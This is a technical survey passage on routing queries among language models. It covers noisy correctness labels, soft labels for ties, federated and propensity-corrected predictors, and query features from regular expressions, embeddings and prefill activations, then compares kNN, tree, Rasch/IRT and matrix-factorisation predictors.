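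The table shows the effect of repeated runs when a second model is right 40% of the time. The last three columns give the chances that the better model gets more right answers, that the two models tie, and that the worse model gets more right answers.

| Runs per model | Variance | Standard deviation | Better model ahead | Tie | Worse model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
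| 5 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 25 | 0.0096 | 0.10 | 90% | 4% | 6% |

This noise does less harm to a per-candidate predictor than to a classifier that learns which model wins. Across many similar queries, the first model's marks average 0.6 and the second's 0.4, and a predictor trained on enough of them will learn those values. Suppose the second model is cheaper and so wins ties. With one run of each model per query, it gets the winner label 64% of the time (16% from outright wins and 48% from ties). The classifier therefore learns to choose the worse model, and more queries of the same kind will not correct the mistake.

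For a per-candidate predictor, extra model calls are usually better spent on new queries than on repeats. Suppose the builder estimates a model's accuracy on one kind of query by running n such queries k times each. Let s² be the variance of the model's true accuracy from query to query, and v the average of p(1 − p). The variance of the estimate is

(s² + v/k) / n = (k·s² + v) / B

where B = nk is the total number of calls. With B fixed, this is smallest when k = 1. Repeats make sense when queries with reliable reference answers are scarce, or when the labels name winners.

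*From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise on 200 training queries from each of three benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each query, and six models answered each paraphrase five times, giving 25 results per model and query. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the best model based on one result differed from the best based on all 25 for 47% of queries. On GPQA, the best model changed between samples for 97% of queries. That figure overstates the problem, since even a model that is right 95% of the time has a 72% chance of failing at least once in 25 attempts.

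On GPQA and the mathematics benchmark, most of the variation came from differences between repeated answers to the same wording. On DROP, rewording the query contributed slightly more.

Their method, DARS, replaces the single result with a value computed from all the results for a model and query:

U = average quality − λ × average cost − β × standard deviation of quality

The last term, with β = 0.2 by default, penalises models whose results vary. Lai and colleagues retrained seven existing routers on these labels and tested each on three benchmarks in two ways. The new labels improved 40 of the 42 scores, usually by less than 0.04 on a scale where 1 means perfect performance at no cost. But DARS used 25 times as many results as the ordinary routers, on the same queries. The comparison doesn't show whether running 25 times as many queries once each would have worked better.

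For one router, averaging raised the mean score from 0.612 to 0.626, and the penalty added a larger gain, raising it to 0.648. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the average, so the penalty adds no information beyond the average. It still widens the gap between steady and unsteady models, lowering an average of 0.6 to 0.50 but an average of 0.9 only to 0.84.

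Three versions with three answers each worked nearly as well as five versions with five answers each. Lai and colleagues also tried starting with four results and collecting up to nine only if the results varied a lot or the top two models were close. This took an average of 7.75 results per model and query on GPQA. Even nine results per model and query would raise SPROUT's answer calls from 575,133 to about 5.2 million.

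### Ties and clusters of similar queries

A builder who trains a classifier on winner labels also has to decide which model to name when several are right. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, point out that a weak model that happens to get one question right looks as good there as a specialist. Their method, CASLR, uses similar queries to tell them apart:

1. It converts each training query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups the embeddings into clusters.
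2. It counts how many queries in each cluster each candidate answered correctly.
3. For each query, it gives candidates that answered wrongly a label of zero. It divides the label among the others by a softmax of their cluster scores, so that stronger candidates receive a larger share.
4. It trains a small text classifier to reproduce these soft labels.

Suppose a cluster has 100 queries, of which model A answered 80 correctly and model B 60, and both got the current query right. A's share of the label is

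e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))

where u is the cluster score. If u is the proportion of right answers, 0.8 and 0.6, then A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.45. The published formula defines u as the count, 80 and 60, and then A gets all but about two billionths of the label. That would be almost the same as naming A outright. Since soft labels performed very differently from hard ones in the experiments, the team probably rescaled the counts.

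With five models and seven benchmarks, the router trained on soft labels averaged 79.79%. The same router trained on hard labels, which name the best correct model in the cluster, averaged 71.30%, lower than the best single model's 77.23%. The soft-label router scored only 0.97 points higher than using the best model for each benchmark, which scored 78.82%. The oracle scored 90.00%.

A classifier that counted every correct candidate as a positive example, and so had no ties to break, scored 76.14%, below the best single model. CASLR also still depends on single runs, so a strong model that happens to answer a query incorrectly in its one run gets a label of zero for that query.

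### Matrices with missing entries

Each new model adds a column to the matrix, which for SPROUT means another 44,241 calls. A company that already uses several models accumulates records of real queries, but usually with only one model's answer to each. With 11 models and one answer per query, a matrix built from these records is 91% empty.

The simplest remedy is to fit each candidate model's predictor only to the queries that model answered. *Federate the Router* (Askin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does this with two kinds of predictor. The first is a neural network whose first layers are shared by all the models, with a separate output for each. An answer from one model trains that model's output and the shared layers, so it also indirectly improves predictions for the other models. The second clusters similar queries and averages each model's observed results within each cluster.

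An organisation may have few records, cover only some kinds of query and be unable to share its users' text. Askin and colleagues therefore train the predictors across organisations by federated learning, in which each one trains on its own data and shares only the resulting parameters or summary statistics. For the neural network, a central server averages the parameters and sends them back for another round. For the clusters, it combines the averages, weighting each by the number of answers behind it:

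accuracy of model m in cluster k = Σᵢ nᵢ aᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ

where organisation i has nᵢ answers from model m in cluster k, with average accuracy aᵢ.

One experiment simulated ten organisations with different mixes of queries from RouterBench, keeping one model's result per query. Each router was scored by the area under its curve of accuracy against cost, where higher is better. The shared neural network scored 0.750, while networks trained by single organisations averaged 0.683. The clustering predictor scored 0.747 when shared and averaged 0.655 when trained by single organisations. Both shared predictors did about as well as ones trained on all the data in one place.

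When the organisations' queries had almost nothing in common, the shared network did worse than a local one for some organisations. Askin and colleagues then combined the two networks' predictions, giving more weight to the network with the smaller error on the organisation's own records. The combined prediction generally matched or beat both.

### When past routing decided who answered

In Askin and colleagues' simulation, each organisation had its own preferences among models. A working router creates a harder problem because it is designed to send difficult queries to strong models.

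Suppose half of all queries are easy and half are hard. An expensive model correctly answers 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and a cheap model 90% and 30%. Across all queries, the expensive model's accuracy is 82.5% and the cheap model's is 60%. If the old router sent 90% of the hard queries and 10% of the easy ones to the expensive model, and the rest to the cheap one, their accuracies in the logs would be 72.5% and 84%, so the cheap model would appear better. A predictor avoids this error only if it can tell easy queries from hard ones and so estimate accuracy separately for each group.

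Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the averages by dividing each result by the probability that the old router would choose that model for that query. The expensive model's few easy queries get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and its many hard ones get 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1, which brings its average back to 82.5%. However, a few heavily weighted results can dominate the estimate.

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, use a doubly robust estimate, which combines the weights with a correctness predictor. They apply it to accuracy minus λ times cost. For accuracy alone, the estimate for model m on query x is

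p̂_m(x) + [1 if m answered x, otherwise 0] × (y − p̂_m(x)) / q̂_m(x)

where y is the recorded mark and q̂_m(x) is the estimated probability that the old router would choose m. For a model that did not answer the query, the estimate is just the prediction. For the one that did, the formula corrects the prediction by its error, scaled up to stand for similar queries that went elsewhere.

If p and q are the true probabilities, the estimate averages out to

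p̂ + (q / q̂) × (p − p̂)

This equals p if either estimate is right, that is, if q̂ = q or p̂ = p. Suppose the true accuracy p is 0.7 and the predictor gives p̂ = 0.5. If the old router chose this model 20% of the time and q̂ is also 0.2, the average is 0.7. If q̂ is wrongly 0.4, the average is 0.6, which corrects half of the predictor's error. A single estimate can be far outside the range from 0 to 1. With q̂ = 0.2, a right answer counts as 0.5 + 0.5/0.2 = 3, so the values are useful only when combined across many queries.

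In Tsiourvas and colleagues' experiments, ignoring the old router's influence made routing substantially worse. But correcting for that influence assumes, among other things, that the logs record every feature that affected both the choice of model and its success. This assumption fails if, for example, users switch to the expensive model after a cheap one has failed and the logs don't show the first attempt. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) adds that errors in the estimated routing probabilities or predictions can carry over into the result and make its confidence intervals invalid.

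The second assumption is that every model had some chance of receiving every kind of query. A router that always picks its top-scoring model breaks this assumption, because the other models are never chosen and weighting can't make up for missing results. The logs therefore need some random choices. One standard approach, ε-greedy, picks a model at random for a small share ε of queries and follows the predictor for the rest. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats learning from such logs as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees the outcome only of the option it chose.

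*OrcaRouter* (2026) starts from a complete matrix of training data, in which every model has answered every query. After deployment, it can either stay fixed or keep learning from the results of the models it chooses.

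## What the predictor reads from a query

A correctness predictor uses only the query, which a program first converts into numbers. These range from a count of the digits in the query to the internal state of a language model that has processed it. Richer inputs take longer to compute and improve the choice of model less than one might expect.

### Surface features

The features that take the least computation come from matching patterns in the text. The text lengths and punctuation counts that Garg and Sagtani used were no more useful than random numbers, but a longer and better-chosen list can work much better. *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RegexRoute, which computes 128 features with regular expressions, patterns that a program can search for in text. One pattern matches any digit, so counting its matches in "Add 17 and 8." gives 3. Other features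 count formula symbols, words of at least eight letters, short lines or words in Cyrillic.

The team derived the patterns from the internal state of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B:

1. They ran about 20,000 public documents through Gemma and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits Gemma's internal state into 16,384 components, few of which are active at any one token.
2. They grouped components whose activity varied together across documents into 128 families.
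3. They gave Claude Opus 5 a description of each family and the tokens associated with it, and asked for three regular expressions that would match the same kind of text.
4. They checked how well each expression ranked the documents by the family's activity, returned the scores to Claude for three more attempts, and kept the best of the six.

These steps used no routing data. The team then trained a forest of decision trees to predict every candidate's score from the 128 numbers. When a query arrives, the router runs only the regular expressions and the forest.

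The comparison of inputs covered four benchmarks with pools of 9 to 112 models, and the same type of forest was trained each time. The fixed instructions that benchmarks wrap around their questions were removed beforehand, because a router can learn to recognise a benchmark by its instructions, and that would not work on real queries.

| Input | Median time per query | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
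| None (best single model) | – | 73.50% |
| 32 regular expressions | 1.4 ms (CPU) | 76.06% |
| 128 regular expressions | 2.2 ms (CPU) | 76.43% |
| MiniLM-L6, a small sentence encoder | 5.0 ms (GPU) | 75.02% |
| E5-base, a larger sentence encoder | 8.2 ms (GPU) | 74.92% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model | 19.5 ms (GPU) | 76.33% |

The best neural input, a vector from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reached 76.41%. Word and character frequencies reached 75.70%, and regular expressions that Claude wrote without guidance from the autoencoder reached 75.67%.

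RegexRoute and Llama nearly tie on average, but RegexRoute was 0.9 points ahead on one benchmark and 0.5 behind on another. One of the benchmarks also contains all the queries of another. The regular expressions' accuracy depends on using them with the forest. With a nearest-neighbour predictor they scored 75.01%, a point below Qwen2.5-0.5B, probably because distances between lists of unrelated counts mean little.

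A router that depends on surface patterns might fail when users phrase their queries differently. To test this, Lu and colleagues had another language model rewrite every test query in four ways without changing the facts or answer options. They did not retrain the routers.

| Rewriting | 128 regular expressions | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GTE-base, a sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.43% | 76.33% | 75.09% |
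| Spelling mistakes | 76.43% | 75.80% | 74.58% |
| Synonyms | 75.74% | 75.28% | 74.68% |
| Restructured sentences | 75.41% | 75.71% | 74.91% |
| Full paraphrase | 74.92% | 75.18% | 74.72% |

RegexRoute lost 0.81 points on average and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 0.84. RegexRoute did better after misspellings and synonyms, while Qwen2.5-0.5B did better when the sentence structure changed. The sentence encoders lost less but started lower. The test reuses the candidates' scores on the original wording, so it misses cases where the new wording would have changed a candidate's answer. Lai and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that such cases are common on some tasks.

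These features seem to work largely by revealing the type of question. For each test query, the team found the twenty other queries that the forest treated most similarly to it. About 68% of them came from the same source dataset as the query, compared with 18% for random pairs. The figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B was also 68%. A table that assigns one model to each task type uses much the same information.

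### Sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder turns the query into an embedding, usually several hundred numbers long. It computes a vector for each token, then averages the vectors or uses only the one for a special marker token. Router builders often freeze the encoder and train only the small predictor that takes its output.

Embeddings capture the subject of a query better than its difficulty. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) gives the example of two requests about Python, one for a piece of syntax and the other for the cause of a timing bug across several functions. Their embeddings may be close, yet a weak model could handle the first and fail on the second.

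In Lu and colleagues' comparison, routers with sentence encoders averaged 74.92% to 75.09%, about 1.5 points above the best single model. Routers using vectors from general language models did better, at 76.33% to 76.41%, and the size of the language model made little difference. Encoding one query took 5 to 22 milliseconds on a GPU. On a CPU, it took 12 milliseconds with the smallest encoder and about 200 with the larger ones.

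### Questions about the query

SeLMRoute replaces the embedding with answers to sixteen fixed questions about what the query requires. The questions go to JEV, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer. Eight are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a correct answer depends on recent information. The other eight ask for a rating on four levels, for example of how many requirements the answer must meet at once. A yes-or-no question gives one probability and a rating gives four, so the predictor receives 8 + 8 × 4 = 40 numbers. An ensemble of decision trees predicts each candidate's score from these numbers.

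Keeping the probabilities preserves some of JEV's uncertainty. For example, a rating with probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.20 and one with probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 both have level three as the most likely answer, but the first is much less certain.

Perifanis and colleagues tested this on LLMRouterBench's pool of twenty small models, with five random splits into training and test queries.

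| Input | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across splits |
|---|---|---|
| None (best single model) | 68.81% | 0.34 |
| Word frequencies | 70.87% | 0.78 |
| The benchmark's domain label (one of five) | 71.08% | 1.03 |
| GTE-Qwen2, a large text encoder | 71.16% | 0.74 |
| SeLMRoute, likeliest answers only | 71.20% | 0.59 |
| SeLMRoute, 40 probabilities | 72.08% | 0.45 |

The 40 probabilities did best, but only by about a point. A label such as "mathematics" or "code", with no information about the individual query, gave most of the gain. In a separate five-fold test, the probabilities beat the most likely answers by 0.83 points, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 1.84, so the difference could be due to chance.

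Accuracy depends on the quality of the answers, and it fell from 72.64% to 70.53% when Laya, an open-weight model, replaced JEV. JEV was less accurate when it chose the candidate itself, reaching 68.78% when given anonymous profiles of the candidates' past results, compared with 72.57% when the trees chose from its answers. The trees learn from thousands of marks how each candidate performs on queries that fit JEV's description.

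The most useful questions were about what a query requires rather than its subject matter. Removing the question about the number of simultaneous requirements lowered the result by 0.60 points, and removing the one about combining information from different parts of the query lowered it by 0.51. Removing the questions about mathematics or code slightly improved the result, perhaps because other answers already contained that information.

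Answering the questions takes up much of the router's running time. A version with twelve questions cut the input to JEV by about 34% and the 95th-percentile delay by about 18%, and scored 72.49%, compared with 72.64% for the full list. The questions let a person inspect the router's inputs, but a fixed list may leave something out. When the team excluded a whole domain, such as mathematics, from training and tested on it, GTE-Qwen2 averaged 67.31% and SeLMRoute 65.66%.

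### Activations during prefill

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time. During prefill, the model holds a vector for each prompt token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. These vectors are the model's activations, and the running total from layer to layer is the residual stream. A router can run prefill on an open-weight model, stop before the model writes any of the answer, and pass some of the vectors to a predictor.

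The builder has to choose which tokens and layers to use. The last token of the prompt is the usual choice, because most language models compute each token's vector from that token and earlier ones only, so only the last can reflect the whole query. The average over all tokens is an alternative. Among layers, Varshney and colleagues searched the upper half of the network for the one where queries that a candidate answered correctly lie furthest from those it got wrong. They measured this by

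J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two groups, and tr Σ₁ and tr Σ₀ are the sums of the variances of their components. J is large when the groups are far apart compared with their spread. The choice of layer had a modest effect. In 15 of 18 combinations of encoder and candidate pool, the layer with the highest J scored less than 0.01 above the average layer in the upper half. The largest gain came from Qwen3.5-122B, the biggest encoder, on a pool of nine models. There the average layer scored 0.853, the final layer 0.868 and the layer with the highest J 0.873.

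These numbers are AUC values. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random query the candidate model got right than to a random query it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The simplest predictor for such vectors is a linear probe. If h(x) is the vector for query x, the probe for candidate m computes

p̂_m(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_m · h(x) + b_m))

The weights w_m give a direction in the space of activations, and queries further along it get higher probabilities. To fit a probe, the builder

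1. runs prefill on every training query and stores the chosen vectors;
2. rescales each component to mean 0 and variance 1, and may compress the vectors to a hundred or so components;
3. finds the w_m and b_m that minimise the following sum over the training queries, where y is the candidate's mark:

   −Σ [y log p̂_m + (1 − y) log(1 − p̂_m)] + α‖w_m‖²

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe could fit the training marks perfectly by chance, because activation vectors can have far more components than there are training queries. The language model stays frozen.

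### Predicting a model's own success

The most direct use of a probe is to predict whether the model that supplies the activations will answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado et al., 2025) does this with linear probes that use only the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi et al., 2026) also predicts success from activations before generation. Varshney et al. infer from this work that directions associated with correctness form in the residual stream during prefill.

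This approach has two practical problems for routing. The builder can't get activations from a closed model such as GPT-5.4, and a router with nine candidates would have to run prefill on all of them before choosing. Varshney and colleagues therefore separate the encoder, which supplies the activations, from the target, whose correctness the probe predicts.

They also ran six open-weight models both as encoders and as targets in a pool of nine, so their data can be used to compare a model's own activations with another model's. The table gives the AUC for predicting each target, first from its own activations and then from those of Qwen3.5-122B.

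| Target | Own activations | Qwen3.5-122B's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.804 | 0.862 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.826 | 0.886 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.886 | 0.886 |

For five of the six target models, another model's activations predicted the target's success better than its own did. This suggests that a model's activations don't hold special information about its own abilities. Probes on Qwen3.5-122B also predicted the success of closed models, with an AUC of 0.864 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.852 for GPT-5.4.

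Varshney and colleagues attribute the differences between encoders to the geometry of their activations, including a higher J in the better ones. J measures how far apart the right and wrong answers lie, which is nearly the same as how well a linear probe can separate them, so it is useful for picking a layer but explains little about why some encoders are better.

### Activations against text-only inputs

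Varshney and colleagues' full router feeds the activations to a small neural network that outputs a probability for every candidate at once. For a fair comparison, they tried more than 1,300 configurations of text-only routers. The inputs to these included embeddings from several encoders, records of similar queries, readability scores and how far the text could be compressed. The predictors ranged from logistic regression to fine-tuned text classifiers. The table compares the activation router with the strongest text-only one, a neural network that takes embeddings.

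| Pool | AUC, activations | AUC, text only | Best accuracy, activations | Best accuracy, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 frontier models | 0.856 | 0.804 | 76.45% | 73.45% |
| 20 small models | 0.826 | 0.760 | 75.48% | 74.12% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 0.882 | 0.807 | 83.36% | 83.27% |

The activation router had a clearly higher AUC in all three pools, but it chose models significantly more accurately only in the frontier pool, where it closed 46% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle. In the mixed pool, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −0.69 to 0.83 points.

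The activation router took 510 milliseconds to choose a model, compared with 159 for a text-only router. The answers took about a minute on average, so the extra delay hardly matters for these models, though it would for a model that replies in a second.

### A smaller encoder that also predicts length

Varshney and colleagues' strongest encoders have 35 and 122 billion parameters. Milios and Pal use a much smaller model, the frozen Qwen3-4B, which they call the scout, to predict both the success and the output length of other models. They combine its last-token and average activations from eight layers into one vector and fit two linear probes for each candidate model. The candidates are deepseek-v4-flash and two gpt-oss models, each of the latter at two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the nine datasets provides 275 to 550 training problems.

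Repeating the success predictions with an embedding model of the same size tests whether the activations carry more information than a text embedding does. The activations gave a higher AUC on all nine datasets, for instance 0.83 against 0.75 on LiveCodeBench and 0.72 against 0.64 on MMLU-Pro. Success on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, was nearly unpredictable either way (0.57 against 0.54).

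Length matters because a reasoning model's cost depends on how much it writes. On LiveCodeBench, each model's output was 11 to 121 times longer on its 90th-percentile problem than on its 10th, depending on the model. Milios and Pal's second probe predicts the logarithm of the length, and the prediction needs a correction when it is converted back to tokens. If a model writes 100 tokens on one query and 10,000 on another, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1,000 tokens, while the true average is 5,050. Milios and Pal estimate the correction from the probe's errors on the training problems.

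Predicting response length saved 9% to 33% of the cost at equal accuracy on eight of the nine datasets, compared with a router that had the same success predictions but assumed that each model always writes its median length. Knowing the actual lengths in advance would have saved 29% to 61%. On the ninth dataset, BigCodeBench, solutions were short and similar, and the length probe saved almost nothing.

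In code and mathematics, hard problems tend to get long answers, so estimating length from predicted success worked nearly as well as using the length probe. On MMLU-Pro, difficulty explained little of the variation in answer length, and the probe saved 18% compared with that estimate.

The scout's pass over the prompt took 19 to 28 milliseconds on one high-end GPU, and both probes use the same pass. The candidate models are so cheap that the pass still used up 2% to 10% of the saving on four datasets and about 30% on two datasets with long prompts. Larger scouts, up to 14 billion parameters, did not increase the saving.

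### Why one model's activations predict another's success

A scout's activations depend on the query and not on the candidate, so Qwen3-4B produces the same vectors for a problem whichever model will answer it. Everything specific to a candidate comes from the weights w_m, which are fitted to its column of the label matrix. A probe works when the vectors represent some property of the query that affects the candidate's chances of answering correctly, such as its subject or the number of steps it requires. The scout may represent such a property without being able to solve the problem.

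Many of these properties affect all candidates in the same way. In Varshney and colleagues' mixed pool, the nine models were either all right or all wrong on 65% of queries. Milios and Pal found a similar pattern in output lengths. With one exception, the other candidates' lengths on a problem explained 42% to 96% of the variation in a candidate's length.

A probe can have a high AUC because it detects difficulty that the models share, which doesn't help with routing. Suppose half the queries are easy and half are hard, and models A and B are each right on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. A probe that recognises only whether a query is easy has an AUC of 0.81 for both models, but it gives them the same probability on every query, so it can't help choose between them. This may be why the activation router's AUC was so much higher in the mixed pool while its accuracy was practically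 the same.

Differences in length between candidates are much harder to predict. On LiveCodeBench, Milios and Pal's probes explained 75% of the variation in the candidates' shared length, but only 41% of the variation in the differences between them. They also tested the router on two strong candidates, after recalculating costs as if both charged the same price per token. Knowing the true lengths would have saved 11% to 36% of the cost, but the router saved at most 7%.

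Nothing computed from the query can predict the random variation between repeated answers. There is also no evidence that the activations cause the success they predict. Varshney and colleagues describe their results as correlational because they did not alter any activations to see whether the answers changed. A probe may therefore rely on a feature that only correlates with difficulty in the training data, such as the style of one benchmark's questions, and its predictions can be wrong on queries where that correlation doesn't hold.

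## Types of predictor, and how they handle new candidate models

Several kinds of correctness predictor can use the same query features. They differ in what they assume about how a query relates to a candidate's success, and in how much of what they learn applies to every candidate. The second difference matters most when a new model joins the pool, because the builder has few or no answers from it.

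### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour predictor, or kNN, stores every training query's embedding with its row of the label matrix. For a new query x, it finds the k training queries with the closest embeddings and averages each candidate's marks on them:

p̂_m(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ y(xᵢ, m), where x₁ to x_k are the nearest training queries

Suppose k = 5 and the nearest queries have these marks:

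| Neighbour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted probability | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The router picks A if only accuracy matters. If the choice rule subtracts 0.25 from A's value for its cost and nothing from the others, the router picks B.

kNN has no training loss, because it fits nothing. The builder chooses only k and a measure of distance. It can represent any specialist, provided that the queries the specialist is good at lie close together.

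Its main weakness is noise. With five neighbours, predictions move in steps of 0.2. A gap like the one in the table would not be unusual even if A and B were each right 60% of the time on such queries. A larger k reduces the noise but brings in less similar queries. If k covers the whole training set, every prediction equals the candidate's average accuracy, and a router that considers only accuracy always picks the best single model.

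### One regression or tree ensemble per candidate

A builder can instead fit a separate regression to each candidate's column of the label matrix. Logistic regression has the same form as the linear probes in the previous section, with any embedding e(x) as its input:

p̂_m(x) = σ(w_m · e(x) + b_m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Ridge regression omits σ and minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

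Σ (y − w_m · e(x) − b_m)² + α‖w_m‖²

It handles partial credit directly, but its predictions can fall below 0 or above 1.

The candidates share only the embedding. Each has its own weights, so predicted accuracy can rise for one model in a direction where it falls for another, which is enough to represent specialists. But each regression's prediction can only rise or fall steadily along any direction. It can't represent a model that does well on short and very long queries but badly on those in between, unless some component of the embedding already separates them. When labels are scarce, the penalty keeps the weights near zero and the predictions near the candidate's average.

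Gradient-boosted trees can represent such patterns. They add up many small decision trees:

F_m(x) = F₀ + η Σₜ hₜ(x), with p̂_m(x) = σ(F_m(x))

F₀ sets the starting prediction to the candidate's average accuracy, and η, often about 0.1, keeps each tree's contribution small. The loss is the cross-entropy given earlier for linear probes, without the penalty on large weights. Training adds one tree at a time and fits each to the remaining errors, y − p̂. Suppose a candidate is right on 70% of queries overall, but on only 50% of the third that contain formulas and on 80% of the rest. At the start, every prediction is 0.7, so the errors average −0.2 on queries with formulas and +0.1 on the others. The first tree splits the queries by whether they contain formulas and moves the two groups' predictions slightly apart. Later trees continue this correction or split on other features.

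Trees work best when each input number means something by itself, like RegexRoute's pattern counts or SeLMRoute's answers about a query. They are less suited to sentence embeddings, because the meaning is spread over hundreds of numbers and each split uses only one. They also can't extrapolate, so a query ten times longer than any in the training set gets the same prediction as one just past the last split on length. With few labels per candidate, they can fit the noise in those labels.

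### Shared networks and fine-tuned language models

A multi-output neural network passes the embedding through layers that all candidates share, and then has one output for each candidate:

h(x) = ReLU(A e(x) + a)

p̂_m(x) = σ(w_m · h(x) + b_m)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network represent nonlinear relations. Training minimises the cross-entropy summed over every recorded query-candidate pair, so the shared layers learn from every candidate's answers, as they do in Askin and colleagues' network.

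A small network shared between candidates may also fail to learn the differences that decide which one to choose. Candidates tend to succeed and fail on the same queries, so the network can achieve most of its loss reduction by learning how hard a query is for all of them. The differences between candidates contribute much less to the loss.

The networks described so far take a frozen embedding as input. A builder can also train the text encoder itself, so that its vectors represent whatever helps predict success. Routoo (Mohammadshahi, Shaikh and Yazdani, 2024) does this by fine-tuning a language model with cross-entropy loss on records of correct answers. Šakota and colleagues' predictor includes the candidate's name in its input text, so all candidates share the same weights.

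A fine-tuned model can represent nearly any pattern of accuracy, including that of specialist models, but it has millions of weights or more to fit. That may be why Ong and colleagues' BERT classifier gained so much from extra training data.

### The Rasch model

Psychologists have long estimated people's abilities from tests in which each question has its own difficulty. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a simple model for this in 1960. For routing, the candidates take the place of the people and the queries the place of the questions:

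p̂_m(x) = σ(θ_m − d_x)

Each candidate has one ability θ_m and each query has one difficulty d_x. When the two are equal, the predicted probability that the candidate answers correctly is 0.5. A builder fits the abilities and difficulties by minimising the cross-entropy over the label matrix. The original model estimates a query's difficulty from the answers to it, but a new query has no answers yet, so a router has to predict d_x from the query's features.

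Suppose A has an ability of 2 and B an ability of 0.

| Difficulty of the query | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 1 (medium) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 5 (very hard) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If candidate A has higher ability than candidate B, the Rasch model gives A a higher predicted accuracy on every query. It can't represent a specialist that is better only on certain kinds of query, so a router that uses it and considers only accuracy always picks the candidate with the highest ability. The router can still save money if its choice rule also accounts for price. For example, if the rule subtracts 0.1 more from A's predicted accuracy than from B's, the router sends queries of medium difficulty to A. It sends easy and very hard ones to B, because A is barely more likely to answer them correctly.

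Later models in item response theory, the field that grew from this work, add a discrimination parameter a_x that controls how sharply a query separates weak candidates from strong ones:

p̂_m(x) = σ(a_x (θ_m − d_x))

As long as a_x is positive, the order of the candidates is still the same on every query. Representing specialists takes several abilities per candidate. In the multidimensional form, θ_m and a_x are vectors:

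p̂_m(x) = σ(a_x · θ_m − b_x)

Suppose the first dimension is mathematics and the second is programming. A's abilities are (2, 0), B's are (0, 2), and b_x = 0.5. For a mathematics query with a_x = (1, 0), A's predicted probability of answering correctly is 0.82 and B's is 0.38. A programming query with a_x = (0, 1) swaps the two probabilities.

### IRT-Router

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, apply the multidimensional form to 20 language models, with 25 ability dimensions. A frozen BERT encoder turns each query into an embedding e(x). The same encoder turns a short description of each candidate, including its developer, release date and main features, into an embedding e(m). Three matrices convert these into the parameters:

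θ_m = W_θ e(m), a_x = W_a e(x), b_x = W_b e(x)

Training fits only the three matrices, using the cross-entropy loss. A second version replaces the dot product with a small neural network and assigns each dimension a named ability. This version groups similar training queries into clusters, and a language model reads five sample queries from each cluster and lists the abilities they need. A new query gets the average of its five nearest neighbours' lists.

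On held-out queries from eight datasets, with a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on cost, the first version scored 80.67% for $0.42. Sending every query to GPT-4o scored 77.53% for $12.93. But the pool had a better single model than GPT-4o. DeepSeek-Chat averaged 81% on the training queries and cost $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Using it for every query would probably have been about as accurate as the router.

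The router sent queries to different models according to estimated difficulty. It sent 80% of the hardest 30% to DeepSeek-Chat and 99% of the easiest 30% to a compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B that cost $0.20 per million tokens. But its choice was the best of the 20 candidates on only 2.72% of queries, less than the 5% expected from a random pick. It was one of the best five on 47.85%, compared with 25% at random. Song and colleagues attribute the 2.72% partly to several candidates having about the same performance and cost.

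The fitted parameters are also presented as explanations that a person can check. Llama 3.1 70B's estimated ability was at least as high as the 8B version's in every dimension, as one would expect. The estimated difficulties of two mathematics problems matched the order of their official levels, but two problems are very little evidence. Item response theory assumes that greater ability never lowers the chance of success, but the published formula allows negative values in a_x. Where a value is negative, higher ability in that dimension lowers the predicted chance of success, so calling the dimensions abilities is not fully justified.

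### Matrix factorisation

Recommendation systems have a similar problem. They predict how a user would rate an item from a table of earlier ratings, much as a router predicts a mark from the label matrix. Matrix factorisation gives each row and each column of the table a short vector, and predicts each entry from the dot product of the two:

p̂_m(x) = σ(u_m · V e(x) + b)

Each candidate m has its own vector u_m, while all candidates share the matrix V, which maps the query embedding to a vector of the same length as u_m. Ong and colleagues used a factorisation for their votes. EmbedLLM (Zhuang, Wu and co-authors, 2025) uses one to learn a compact vector for each language model from records of which questions that model answered correctly.

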